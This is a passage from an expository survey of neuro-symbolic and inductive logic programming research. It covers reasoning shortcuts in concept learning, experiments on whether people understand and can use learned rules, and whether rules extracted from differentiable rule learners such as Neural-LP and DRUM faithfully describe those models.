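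Checking for shortcuts can take a lot of computation. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a one-to-one matching is the only solution is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true. No known method is fast in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the ways to make a formula true. Picking the fewest extra constraints from a given list to remove the shortcuts is NP-hard.

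Their search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, though it stopped once it had found 10,000 alternatives. Requiring one-to-one matchings left no shortcuts in two of the tasks. Even with that requirement, both driving tasks reached the 10,000 limit, but the researchers used only a few made-up samples for these, so a full training set might rule out more alternatives. On one driving task, their repair method had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to writing down the answer. They report that repair failed on the other, which is puzzling because fixing every output always leaves exactly one solution.

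### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, but a few labels may not help much. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where the label is the sum and the training data contain only some of the possible pairs. They used several neuro-symbolic systems, which combine networks and rules in different ways, and the table gives concept F1 scores for three of them. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

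| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Label every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Label every 4 and 9, and encourage even use of all concepts | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A prototype is a reference point for a concept, computed by the network from one or more labelled examples. The network classifies a new image by its closest prototype. While it learns from the sums, it must also keep similar images together, so one labelled 4 can influence how it treats all the other 4s. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes another system that uses a single labelled example per concept to break the tie.

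Prototypes work less well when some concepts have no labelled example. In a puzzle about shapes and colours, DeepProbLog with prototypes scored 0.94 when every concept had a labelled example, 0.65 when one didn't and 0.42 when two didn't. On real driving images, prototypes raised the score from 0.08 to 0.16 with 126 labelled images, but the results varied so much that this gain is uncertain. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that prototypes reduce the number of possible shortcuts, but the proof assumes that each concept's images form a separate cluster, which may well not hold for street scenes.

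Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks at once. In the family example, labels for siblings would expose the swap. Bob and Fay are siblings because they share a parent, Ann. In the upside-down family, Ann is their child and they have no parent in common, so the system would get their label wrong. A second task helps only if the swap changes its labels. Labels for "one of these two is the other's parent" would add nothing, because they are the same in both families.

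A symmetry is easy to miss when choosing training tasks. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network sees a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. It could get both sums right by reading the four digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4. Training it on the products, 20 and 6, as well would rule out that reading but would not leave only the intended one, as they write it does. Order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication, so the network could still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3. To prevent this, you would also have to train it to identify the larger digit in each pair. Their overview lists training on several tasks as effective for addition problems and untested for logic puzzles and driving.

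Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found that tying each network output to exactly one logical atom significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit task. This wouldn't prevent the learner from swapping parent and child in the birth records, because that swap is already one-to-one.

Everything gets harder if the system learns the rules too. With fixed rules, ancestor labels would expose the swap. But a system that could change both parts might keep the swapped network and learn these clauses:

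- ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(Y,X)
- ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(Z,X), ancestor(Z,Y)

The two mistakes cancel out, so every ancestor label is right. In this case, a reader would notice that people seem to be the ancestors of their own parents. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a system must learn both the right concepts and the right rules. In its experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

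### What you can conclude from the rules alone

You can work out every answer a Horn-clause program gives from its rules and facts, even when a network supplies the facts. But the rules don't show that the system recognises parents, because it would print the same rules if it had parents and children reversed.

You can trace an invented predicate through its clauses to predicates that a person supplied. If a network computes the predicate, there are no more clauses, so you need other evidence to tell what it refers to, such as records that someone has already read correctly or probes of the network's activations.

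Marconato and colleagues also describe a check that needs no concept labels. You train several networks until they all predict the task labels correctly, then compare their concepts. If two networks identify different people as the parent on a birth record, at least one has learned a shortcut, but if their concepts all match, they may still have learned the same shortcut.

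## Whether people understand and can use learned rules

Researchers who call rules transparent are making a claim about readers. Even if every predicate in a program means what its name suggests, a reader may misread the program, or read it correctly and gain nothing from it.

You might want readers to be able to do at least three things with learned rules. The first is to follow them, which means working out what they derive from some facts. The second is to predict the model's outputs. For an ILP program this is the same task, because the program is the model. But if someone fitted the two ancestor clauses to the imaginary network that recognises only children and grandchildren, a reader could follow the clauses perfectly and still be wrong about what the network predicts for Ann and Dee. The third is to notice when a rule is wrong, for instance when it makes people the ancestors of their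 own parents.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach its hypothesis to people, who must then perform better than people who studied only the training data.

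ILP systems meet the strong criterion by printing a program, but nobody can tell from the printout whether they meet the ultra-strong one. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, proposed a way to measure it, modelled on the reading comprehension tests that schoolchildren take. The comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S, written C(S,P), is their average accuracy in classifying new cases after they have briefly studied P and can no longer see it. If M(E) is the program that learner M produces from examples E, the ultra-strong criterion requires:

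- C(S,M(E)) > C(S,E)

The right-hand side is the accuracy of people who studied only the examples. Under this definition, a program can be comprehensible to logicians but not to anyone else.

### Reading the ancestor program

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken at least one course in Prolog. Each student read four programs about a family tree, which defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor". The researchers replaced each of these names with p. Some students saw "father" and "mother" in the rule bodies, while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes for the people. For two of the four programs, each student also got a helper predicate, p1, that meant "parent". With the helper, the ancestor program had the usual two clauses, with p for "ancestor" and p1 for "parent", and two more that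 defined p1 as father or mother.

Students answered seven questions about each program. They judged whether p held between two people in five questions and identified which people would satisfy it in the other two. They also had to suggest a meaningful name for p, before or after the questions. The page with the first question showed the program again, so the scores mostly reflect how well students could follow rules they could see, not how well they remembered them.

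| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Mean score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The recursive program, "ancestor", was the hardest. Its average score was about 4.2, compared with 6.2 for "great-grandparent", including the students who gave no name. Yet without the helper, the ancestor program has only 10 literals and the great-grandparent program has 32. The number of literals is therefore a poor measure of how hard a recursive program is to read. Tiredness may explain some of the gap, because everyone got the ancestor program last.

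Wrong names for "ancestor" were typically too general, such as "related", which loses the direction of the relation. Dee and Ann are related to each other, but only one of them is the other's ancestor.

Familiar names in the rule bodies made the programs easier to understand. The helper predicate didn't help in general. Its clearest benefit was in the great-grandparent program, for students who had unfamiliar names and answered the questions before naming p, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The helper shortens that program the most, from 32 literals to 8, and shortens the ancestor program by only one literal. Inventing a predicate may be useful in a learning system that favors short programs, even if it doesn't make them much easier for people to understand.

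Students who named a program correctly also answered more questions correctly, but it isn't clear which caused which. Working through the questions may have helped some of them find the name, and telling students to think of a name first didn't improve their answers. Students who spent longer on the programs tended to score lower (correlation −0.38), so long reading times indicated difficulty more than care.

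### With and without the learned rules

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a rule of made-up chemistry, and Metagol learned the rule from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 students who knew Prolog but not ILP.

Twenty-two of the students first tried to work out the rule from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions, and 5.24 after they saw Metagol's rules. Another 21 students, who did an unrelated task instead of trying to work out the rule, averaged 4.33 after seeing the rules. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant, so the first group's improvement may not have come from practice.

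Muggleton and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The improvement is large, but this was a fairly easy test of the rules, because they contained everything needed to answer the questions and the students had already learned how to run such rules by hand. The result shows that these students could follow a rule they couldn't have found themselves. The learned rule was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have spotted a bad one.

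### Explanations that make people worse

In a later study, learned rules helped with one part of a task and hurt with another. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

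An ILP system called MIPlain learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its strategies rely on pairs. You have a pair when you hold two territories of a winning set and the third is free.

- To win in one move, complete a winning set.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make exactly one pair, so that once your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

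The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half practised with only the correct answers. The other half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers based on the learned program. Everyone then chose moves in new positions without help.

The explanatory effect is the average accuracy of people who saw explanations minus that of people who didn't. It was not significant for one-move wins, positive for two-move wins (p = 0.028), and negative for three-move wins (p = 0.005).

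These results come from one small sample. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many participants already knew the game. A student sample for the Island Game shrank to nine people, only two of whom had practised without explanations.

### How complex is too complex?

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which sets two limits on a useful program. The first assumes that people learn a rule by searching through possible programs, much as an ILP system does. Suppose there are m clause templates, each with at most j conditions, and p predicates to put in them. To write a clause, you choose a template and fill up to j + 1 slots, which gives at most m × p^(j+1) possibilities. If everyone in a group H can understand at most n clauses of a program P, the limit is:

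- B(P,H) = m^n × p^((1+j)n)

The prediction is that explaining a learned program will do harm if the program belongs to a larger space than this. The Island Game had four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Four clauses give about a million programs, and the seven clauses needed for the three-move strategy give about 34 billion.

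With the templates and predicates fixed, the formula is just a limit of n clauses per program. Ai and colleagues estimated n from how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe in writing, which came to about two clauses for the online sample and four for the students. They estimated the limit in the same study they used to test it, so the drop in three-move performance is only weak evidence for the limit. A better test would measure n first and then predict which explanations would do harm in a new game.

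The other limit is the effort of applying a rule, which Ai and colleagues measure by adding up the symbols in every step that a person has to keep in mind. A variable counts as 1, a constant as its number of characters, and an atom as 1 plus its terms, so parent(X,Y) scores 3 and parent(ann,bob) scores 7. The researchers predict that a learned program won't help people unless it takes less effort to apply than a program that solves the problem with the least background knowledge.

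This fits the one-move rule, which matches what people would have done anyway. The two-move rule reduces the mental work, because people can count pairs instead of imagining every reply. The three-move rule also reduces the work by this measure, so only the limit on program size can explain its harm.

This measure may also help explain the trouble students had with the ancestor program. To check whether Ann is an ancestor of Dee, you have to check Bob and then Cal, and remember why you are checking them. The amount to check and remember grows with each generation, even though the program stays the same length.

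### Teaching with learned rules

The group's later trials tested whether explanations from ILP could teach people a general method. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) used merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Participants arranged fruit by weight using a balance scale. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Half of each group saw explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned.

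The researchers analysed 79 of their 124 recruits, leaving out people with unusually high or low scores on a reasoning test. Learning merging first significantly improved sorting, but the explanations had no significant effect on either task. The researchers had predicted that explanations wouldn't help with merging, because the learned rule took no less effort to apply than the simplest solution. Among people who learned merging first, use of merge sort rose from 2.5% to 10% of attempts in the group without explanations, and from zero to 2.5% in the group with them. The explanations may have changed which strategies people tried, but they didn't make merge sort more common.

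Experts had written the explanation templates for these studies by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step with language models. Hopper, an ILP system that learns from failed guesses as Popper does, learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a one-and-seven split gives about 0.54 bits.

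Several language models turned the learned programs into plain English. Three models, two of which had helped write these explanations, then scored them above the handwritten templates from the game and sorting studies. In the human trial, 40 people learned without explanations, 62 got explanations from the language models, and 42 got short ones written by experts. All participants then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and searches through an ordered list.

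The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than either other group, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs a new trial to confirm it. Ai and colleagues suggest that the language models' explanations were too long for the task. Newer models might write better explanations, but the trial gives a good reason to test them on people rather than rely on ratings by language models.

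These trials measured whether people got better at a task. A person could improve without being able to predict what the learned program would do in a particular case, or understand the program but find it too slow to use.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

People may also accept a rule without being able to use it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls a rule comprehensible if people can apply it without mistakes, justifiable if it fits what they already know, and plausible if they are willing to accept it. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days is easy to apply but not justifiable.

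In experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, people did not find shorter rules more plausible than longer ones, although shorter rules are commonly assumed to be better on all these counts. Participants compared pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Over five experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments, and in two of the four domains they preferred the longer rules.

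A longer rule might appeal to people because it gives a fuller picture of the thing it describes, even when one condition is enough. In the mushroom data, one learning method produced the rule that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul. Another produced a rule with five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a silky stalk. Each rule covers about 2,200 mushrooms, all of them poisonous.

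The researchers told participants that they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct, and chose topics on which most people couldn't have done so reliably. The experiments therefore measured whether people accepted the rules, not whether they could follow one, predict a model's behavior or notice a mistake. Each rule also described only one thing, without recursion, so the preference may not extend to rules like the ancestor clauses.

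Fürnkranz and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people using larger models answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently. The two results are compatible because extra conditions can make a rule both more convincing and harder to apply.

### Would readers notice a mistake?

None of these experiments tested whether participants could spot a wrong rule. The closest evidence comes from the preparation for the circuit trial, where language models gave high scores to explanations for one task that wrongly ignored the circuit's structure. Human experts caught the error, but they were checking for technical mistakes and already knew the strategy.

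An ordinary reader might do worse, partly because of the familiar names that make programs easier to read. Muggleton and colleagues expected meaningful names to help because a reader who knows what a program means can partly avoid running it in their head. This works only if the program has that meaning. Suppose a program defines "ancestor" with just the parent and grandparent clauses. A reader who takes the word in its ordinary sense will probably say that Ann is an ancestor of Dee, although the program doesn't derive it. When the rules are a surrogate for another model, such a reader may also trust a description that doesn't match that model.

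Researchers could test this with their existing materials by changing one clause in the ancestor program, calling the predicate "ancestor" for half the readers and p for the rest, and counting how many in each group notice the change.

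## Reading rules from models that learn rules by gradient descent

Popper builds programs out of whole clauses, and each clause is either in the program or not. Gradient descent adjusts numbers in small steps, so researchers who train rule learners this way replace the yes-or-no choice with weights. A model might use the recursive ancestor clause with weight 0.7 and the grandparent clause with weight 0.3. After training, the researchers try to turn the weights back into a list of rules.

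Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, used gradient descent to learn small logic programs with a system called ∂ILP. The user supplies templates, the system generates every clause that fits them, and each combination of clauses gets a weight. Facts have values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. ∂ILP applies the weighted clauses for several rounds, compares the results with the labelled examples, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A few wrong labels do little harm, and the facts can come from a neural network that processes images.

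The drawback is that the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with the number of predicates and rules, as Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*. ∂ILP limits this number by allowing only two rules with at most two conditions each. That is enough to define "ancestor", but a large knowledge graph may have hundreds of relations.

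### Following arrows by multiplying matrices

Two other systems, Neural-LP and DRUM, can handle graphs with tens of thousands of entities because they learn only chain rules. The body of a chain rule leads from X to Y one arrow at a time. The grandparent clause, for example, goes from X to X's child Z and then to Z's child Y.

To follow the arrows, both systems store each relation as a matrix of zeros and ones. This is "parent" for the four-person family, with parents in the rows and children in the columns:

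| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If you multiply this matrix by itself, the entry for X and Y is the sum, over every possible Z, of parent(X,Z) × parent(Z,Y). The result has a 1 for Ann and Cal, a 1 for Bob and Dee, and zeros elsewhere, so its nonzero entries are exactly the grandparent pairs. For a longer chain, you multiply one matrix for each condition in the body.

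The entries of a product can be larger than 1, because they count paths. Suppose you go from a person to one of their parents and then to one of that parent's children. Between full siblings there are two such paths, one through each parent, and between half-siblings there is one. A Horn clause with the same body gives the same result for both pairs, since one path is enough to satisfy the body.

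### A weight for each relation at each step

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) introduced Neural-LP in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*. They start from a model that gives each possible chain a weight and adds up the weighted products. With 12 relations, there are 12³ = 1,728 three-step chains, and usually far too few examples to set that many weights.

Neural-LP instead gives a weight to each relation at each step, which takes only 36 weights. At every step it blends all the matrices according to their weights, and then it multiplies the blends:

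- (Σₖ a(1,k) Mₖ) × (Σₖ a(2,k) Mₖ) × (Σₖ a(3,k) Mₖ)

Here Mₖ is the matrix for relation k, and a(1,k) is the weight of that relation at the first step. Multiplying out the brackets gives all 1,728 chains, each with a confidence equal to the product of its three weights. To allow shorter rules, the model has further weights that let a step continue from any earlier point in the walk, including the start. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, produces all these weights for each relation the model predicts.

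Yang and colleagues recover the rules by following every sequence of choices and multiplying the weights along it. They describe the model as learning a distribution over rules and don't expect it to settle on one. It uses the whole distribution to make predictions.

### How "brother" comes to imply "son"

Thirty-six weights can't hold 1,728 independent confidences. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, show what this does to the rules that Neural-LP learns from data on family relationships. Its top rule for "son" is right: C is A's son if C is the brother of B and B is A's son. In second place is this one:

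- son(B,A) ← brother(B,A)

This rule implies that every brother is his sibling's son. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute its high rank to the condition it shares with the correct rule.

An example with made-up weights shows how this can happen. The model walks from a parent, A, towards A's sons. The first step goes to a known son with weight 0.9. The second step goes to a brother with weight 0.6 or to a child with weight 0.4. With weight 0.7 the second step starts from where the first ended, and with weight 0.3 it starts from A.

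| Walk from A | Confidence | Whom it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Son, then brother | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378 | A's other sons |
| Son, then child | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 | A's grandchildren |
| Brother | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.180 | A's brothers |
| Child | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.120 | A's children |

The first walk is correct, and the last is correct for boys. "Brother" gets its weight from the first walk, and starting from A gets its weight from the last. But the model cannot store the fact that "brother" is useful only after "son", so two bad rules rank above "child".

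Sadeghian and colleagues prove a general version for rules of equal length. You can turn any rule that this kind of model has learned into any other by changing one condition at a time, through intermediate rules that each have at least the confidence of the weaker of the two. If the two rules have three conditions each and none in common, the model must therefore give at least that much confidence to at least two other rules.

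The brother rule is false about families, but it is an accurate reading of the weights. The model does raise the score of A's brothers when it predicts A's sons.

### Several blends added together

DRUM, which Sadeghian and colleagues designed to fix this problem, uses several blended products and adds them up. For each relation it might predict, it computes a matrix of scores:

- S = Σᵢ Πⱼ Σₖ a(i,j,k) Mₖ

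From the inside out, Σₖ adds the weighted relations at one step, Πⱼ multiplies these sums for steps 1 to L, and Σᵢ adds the products from N sub-models. The weight a(i,j,k), between 0 and 1, applies to relation k at step j in sub-model i. If the data contain δ relations, k runs from 1 to 2δ + 1, covering each relation, its reverse, and an identity relation that links each person to themselves. Choosing the identity relation at a step leaves the person unchanged, so DRUM can represent rules with fewer than L conditions. The model predicts the relation between person s and person t if S(s,t) is greater than a threshold, β.

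With enough sub-models, each can hold a single rule, so the weight on "brother" no longer affects other rules. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that for any set of chain rules with any confidences, some choice of weights represents them, although training won't necessarily find it. On the family data with rules of up to three steps, DRUM ranked the right answer first 91% of the time with four sub-models and 85% with one, compared with 80% for Neural-LP.

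The researchers also asked two computer science students, who didn't know which system had produced which list, to read down each list of rules until they reached a wrong one. For "sister", they found ten correct rules in a row from DRUM and three from Neural-LP. For "father", they found five and two, and for "uncle", six each. The students were judging whether the rules were true of families, not whether they matched DRUM's own predictions.

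### What the confidence score misses

To read rules from a DRUM model, researchers give each rule r a confidence score and print the rules that score above an extraction threshold, γ:

- conf(r) = max Σᵢ Πⱼ a(i,j,kⱼ)

Here kⱼ is the relation that the rule uses at step j. A rule shorter than L has several versions, which differ in the steps where it stays put. The maximum uses only the version with the highest score, while the model adds all the versions together.

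Suppose Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent. A model for "ancestor" has one sub-model and two steps, and at each step it gives weight 0.5 to "parent" and 0.5 to staying put. Its prediction threshold is 0.4. It can reach Bob from Ann by following "parent" at either step and staying put at the other. Each path contributes 0.25, so the total is 0.5 and the model predicts that Ann is Bob's ancestor. It can reach Cal from Ann only by following "parent" twice, for a total of 0.25, so it does not predict that Ann is Cal's ancestor. On this family, the parent clause alone derives exactly what the model predicts. But the parent and grandparent clauses both have a confidence score of 0.25, so extraction prints both or neither at any threshold.

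Counting paths causes a deeper mismatch. Wang and colleagues prove that DRUM's score for a pair is a sum over all chain rules of each rule's weight times the number of ways its body matches the data. For example, the flu model mentioned earlier has one sub-model and two steps, with weight 1 on "contact" at the first step, 1 on "diagnose" at the second, and 0 elsewhere. Its prediction threshold is 1.5.

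If Alice has met Bob, who has flu, one path leads from Alice through Bob to flu. Her score is 1, and the model doesn't diagnose her. If she has also met Carol, who has flu too, there are two paths, her score is 2, and the model diagnoses flu. The only rule with any weight is this one:

- diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,Z), diagnose(Z,Y)

The rule's confidence score is 1 × 1 = 1. With an extraction threshold of 1.5, the printed list is empty, although the model does diagnose people. With a threshold below 1, the list contains the rule, which diagnoses Alice after a single contact, although the model does not diagnose her at that point.

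No cleverer way of choosing plain Datalog rules would help. Suppose some Datalog program diagnosed Alice after she had met Bob and Carol. Now replace Carol's name with Bob's everywhere in the data. The four facts about contacts and diagnoses collapse into two, contact(alice,bob) and diagnose(bob,flu). Every step of the derivation still works, because any condition that matched a fact about Carol now matches the same fact about Bob. Plain Datalog has no way to require that two variables stand for different people. The program must therefore diagnose Alice after one contact as well. (A program could mention Carol by name, but then you could repeat the argument with a patient it doesn't name.)

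Wang and colleagues' proof uses the same idea with weights of 0.5 and 1 and a threshold of 0.8, so the result doesn't require a threshold above 1.

The scores of different rules can also add up. If being born in a country and living there each add 0.3 to the score for citizenship, and the threshold is 0.5, the model predicts citizenship only for people who meet both conditions. Neither rule would appear in a list cut off at 0.5. A Datalog rule with both conditions would describe this behaviour correctly, but it isn't a chain, so the standard extraction method doesn't search for it.

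### Sound rules that explain very little

Wang and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold. A rule with a confidence above the prediction threshold needs only one match to trigger a prediction, and other evidence can't lower the score because the weights are never negative. The guarantee doesn't hold for lower extraction thresholds, and Wang and colleagues construct a model for which every one of them gives an unsound list. No threshold guarantees completeness. Tena Cucala and colleagues had earlier proved the corresponding results for Neural-LP, including that some of its models have no faithful Datalog program.

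Sadeghian and colleagues print the top three or top ten rules for a relation, regardless of score, so a rule can come first in the list and still be too weak for one match to produce a prediction.

In practice, sound lists of rules derive few of a model's predictions. Wang and colleagues trained DRUM on 12 standard benchmarks for completing knowledge graphs, set the two thresholds equal, and measured the share of the model's predictions that the rules derived. They tried four thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1. The share was below 7% in every case and zero in some.

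The figures for Neural-LP vary more. Tena Cucala and colleagues found that its rules often derived less than 3% of the predictions on benchmarks from Freebase, a collection of general facts, and NELL, a collection of facts that software gathered from the web. On benchmarks from WordNet, a database of relations between words, the rules typically derived between 5% and 30%. The highest share they report is 54%. With a prediction threshold of 0.5, the rules derived nothing.

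Part of the reason is that a rule's confidence in a three-step Neural-LP model is the product of seven weights, counting those that decide where each step starts. Seven weights of 0.5 multiply to about 0.008. Many weak paths can together push a pair over the prediction threshold, even when the rule behind each path falls far short of it. Each rule on a sound list is true of the model, but a reader who took the DRUM lists for a full account would miss over 90% of what the model predicts.

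### Rules that can count

Wang and colleagues' repair is to allow rules that require two variables to stand for different things. For the flu model, one rule is enough:

- diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,Z₁), diagnose(Z₁,Y), contact(X,Z₂), diagnose(Z₂,Y), Z₁ ≠ Z₂

For example, a rule might be that a person is diagnosed with a disease if they have met two different patients who have it. Wang and colleagues prove that every DRUM model has a faithful set of rules of this kind, and they give an algorithm that finds it.

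The model's counts have no upper limit, but the rules only need to count up to a certain number. If a body has weight w and at least two conditions, ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 matches (rounding β/w down) are enough to exceed the threshold β and trigger a prediction without other evidence. The algorithm checks every combination of bodies and counts up to these limits and keeps those whose total weight exceeds β.

With 12 relations, each of which can also run backwards, there are 24 one-step rule bodies and 24² = 576 two-step bodies. Even if each of these 600 bodies could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations (a 181-digit number) for each relation the model predicts.

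The rules can also be very long. If a two-step body has weight 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the rule needs six different matches. Writing this out takes 12 ordinary conditions and 15 inequalities, one for each pair of matches. "At least six contacts" is easy to understand, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may be hard to interpret. They become harder to interpret when one prediction depends on a mixture of several bodies.

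They also offer an algorithm that needs less computation and works on one dataset at a time. It collects the paths that contributed to each fact the model predicts and turns them into a rule. The rules are sound and derive every prediction on that dataset, and extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark. But each rule starts from a single prediction, and the set may miss predictions the model makes on new data. The rules work better as a record of the evidence for particular predictions than as a general description of the model.

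### Changing the model so that the rules fit

The alternative is to build a model that can't count paths. In SMDRUM, a variant by Wang and colleagues, each sub-model takes the single best path instead of adding up paths. The sub-models' results are still added together, so a prediction can depend on several different chains at once. MMDRUM also replaces that sum with a maximum, so a single chain has to be enough to support a prediction.

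The restriction on MMDRUM makes extraction simple, because the list of all rules with a confidence above the prediction threshold is faithful to the model. The restriction also prevents MMDRUM from learning a rule that requires someone both to have been born in a country and to live there. SMDRUM can learn such rules, but extracting a faithful set from it may take exponential time.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the data. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for four versions each of the WordNet and NELL benchmarks, and for the family data. The test graphs contain entities that did not appear in training.

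| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR (WordNet), v1 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 |
| WN18RR, v2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| WN18RR, v3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| WN18RR, v4 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| NELL-995, v1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995, v2 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| NELL-995, v3 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| NELL-995, v4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On three of the NELL benchmarks, the faithful model, MMDRUM, performs almost as well as DRUM. On WordNet it scores 6 to 14 points lower, mostly because of false positives. In the second WordNet version, all of DRUM's positive predictions are correct, compared with 57% of MMDRUM's, so counting paths evidently helps there. On the first NELL benchmark, MMDRUM finds only 19% of the true facts, against 76% for DRUM. SMDRUM nearly matches DRUM, which suggests that combining different chains matters more on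 this benchmark than counting paths.

MMDRUM has the best score of the three on the family data, but its advantage may depend on the particular thresholds used. On a measure that covers the whole range of thresholds, DRUM and MMDRUM are practically tied, at 94.3% and 94.4%.

Tena Cucala and colleagues made a similar change to Neural-LP, replacing its sums with maximums. They report that accuracy stayed about the same and that the standard extraction then gives faithful rules.

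Faithful rules can still be wrong about the world. One of the top ten rules from MMDRUM on the family data is:

- brother(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), brother(Z,Y)

If Al and Ben are brothers, this rule makes Al his own brother, since you can go from Al to Ben and back. Because the rules are faithful, the model makes the same mistake. You couldn't be sure of that with a rule from an ordinary DRUM list, because the extraction might have introduced the error.

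Two contacts with flu patients are more worrying than one, so a model that adds up evidence may be a better model of flu than any short list of Horn clauses. That is a good reason to keep DRUM where accuracy matters most, but in that case the list of chain rules shouldn't serve as its explanation.

### Branches and alternatives

More recent systems learn rules that aren't chains. Sen and colleagues' model learns its own version of "and", constrained to stay close to the logical one. When several people could fill the middle of a chain, the model takes the best match instead of adding up the matches. It also tends to set most weights to exactly zero. In a task about moving across a grid, the learned rule for going south used only two of the available predicates, one for a target to the south and one for no obstacle there.

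A readable rule can still be odd. From Freebase data, Sen and colleagues learned the rule that a film's release region is the region where a member of its crew got married. This rule may predict release regions quite well, since the release region and the place of marriage both depend on the country where the film was made, but the correlation doesn't explain why the film was released there.

*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) allows rules with branches and loops. It fixes the number of variables and puts a slot between every pair, so four variables give six slots. Each slot holds weights over all the relations plus the option of no condition. GLIDR keeps a score for each person who might fill each variable, and lowers it whenever a condition rules that person out. The scores can't exceed 1, so extra matches don't add up, at least once every weight is 0 or 1.

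During training the weights are usually in between, so Johnson and colleagues still need a way to turn them into rules. They can keep the relation with the largest weight in each slot, or they can keep the top relations that together account for a set share of the weight and join them with "or". They tried several such methods, and none worked best for all rules. For their main comparison, they used the second method with a share of 25%. The table shows how often the right answer came first.

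| Dataset | GLIDR model | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| Alyawarra kinship terms | 73.5% | 61.7% |
| Medical concepts | 87.8% | 71.2% |

These figures are averages over ten runs. They measure accuracy, not agreement with the model, but a drop of 25 points on the family data means that the rules and the model disagree on at least a quarter of the queries. Eight weighted rules for each relation jointly determined the ranking, which also helped the extracted rules somewhat.

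One of the rules shows where the information goes:

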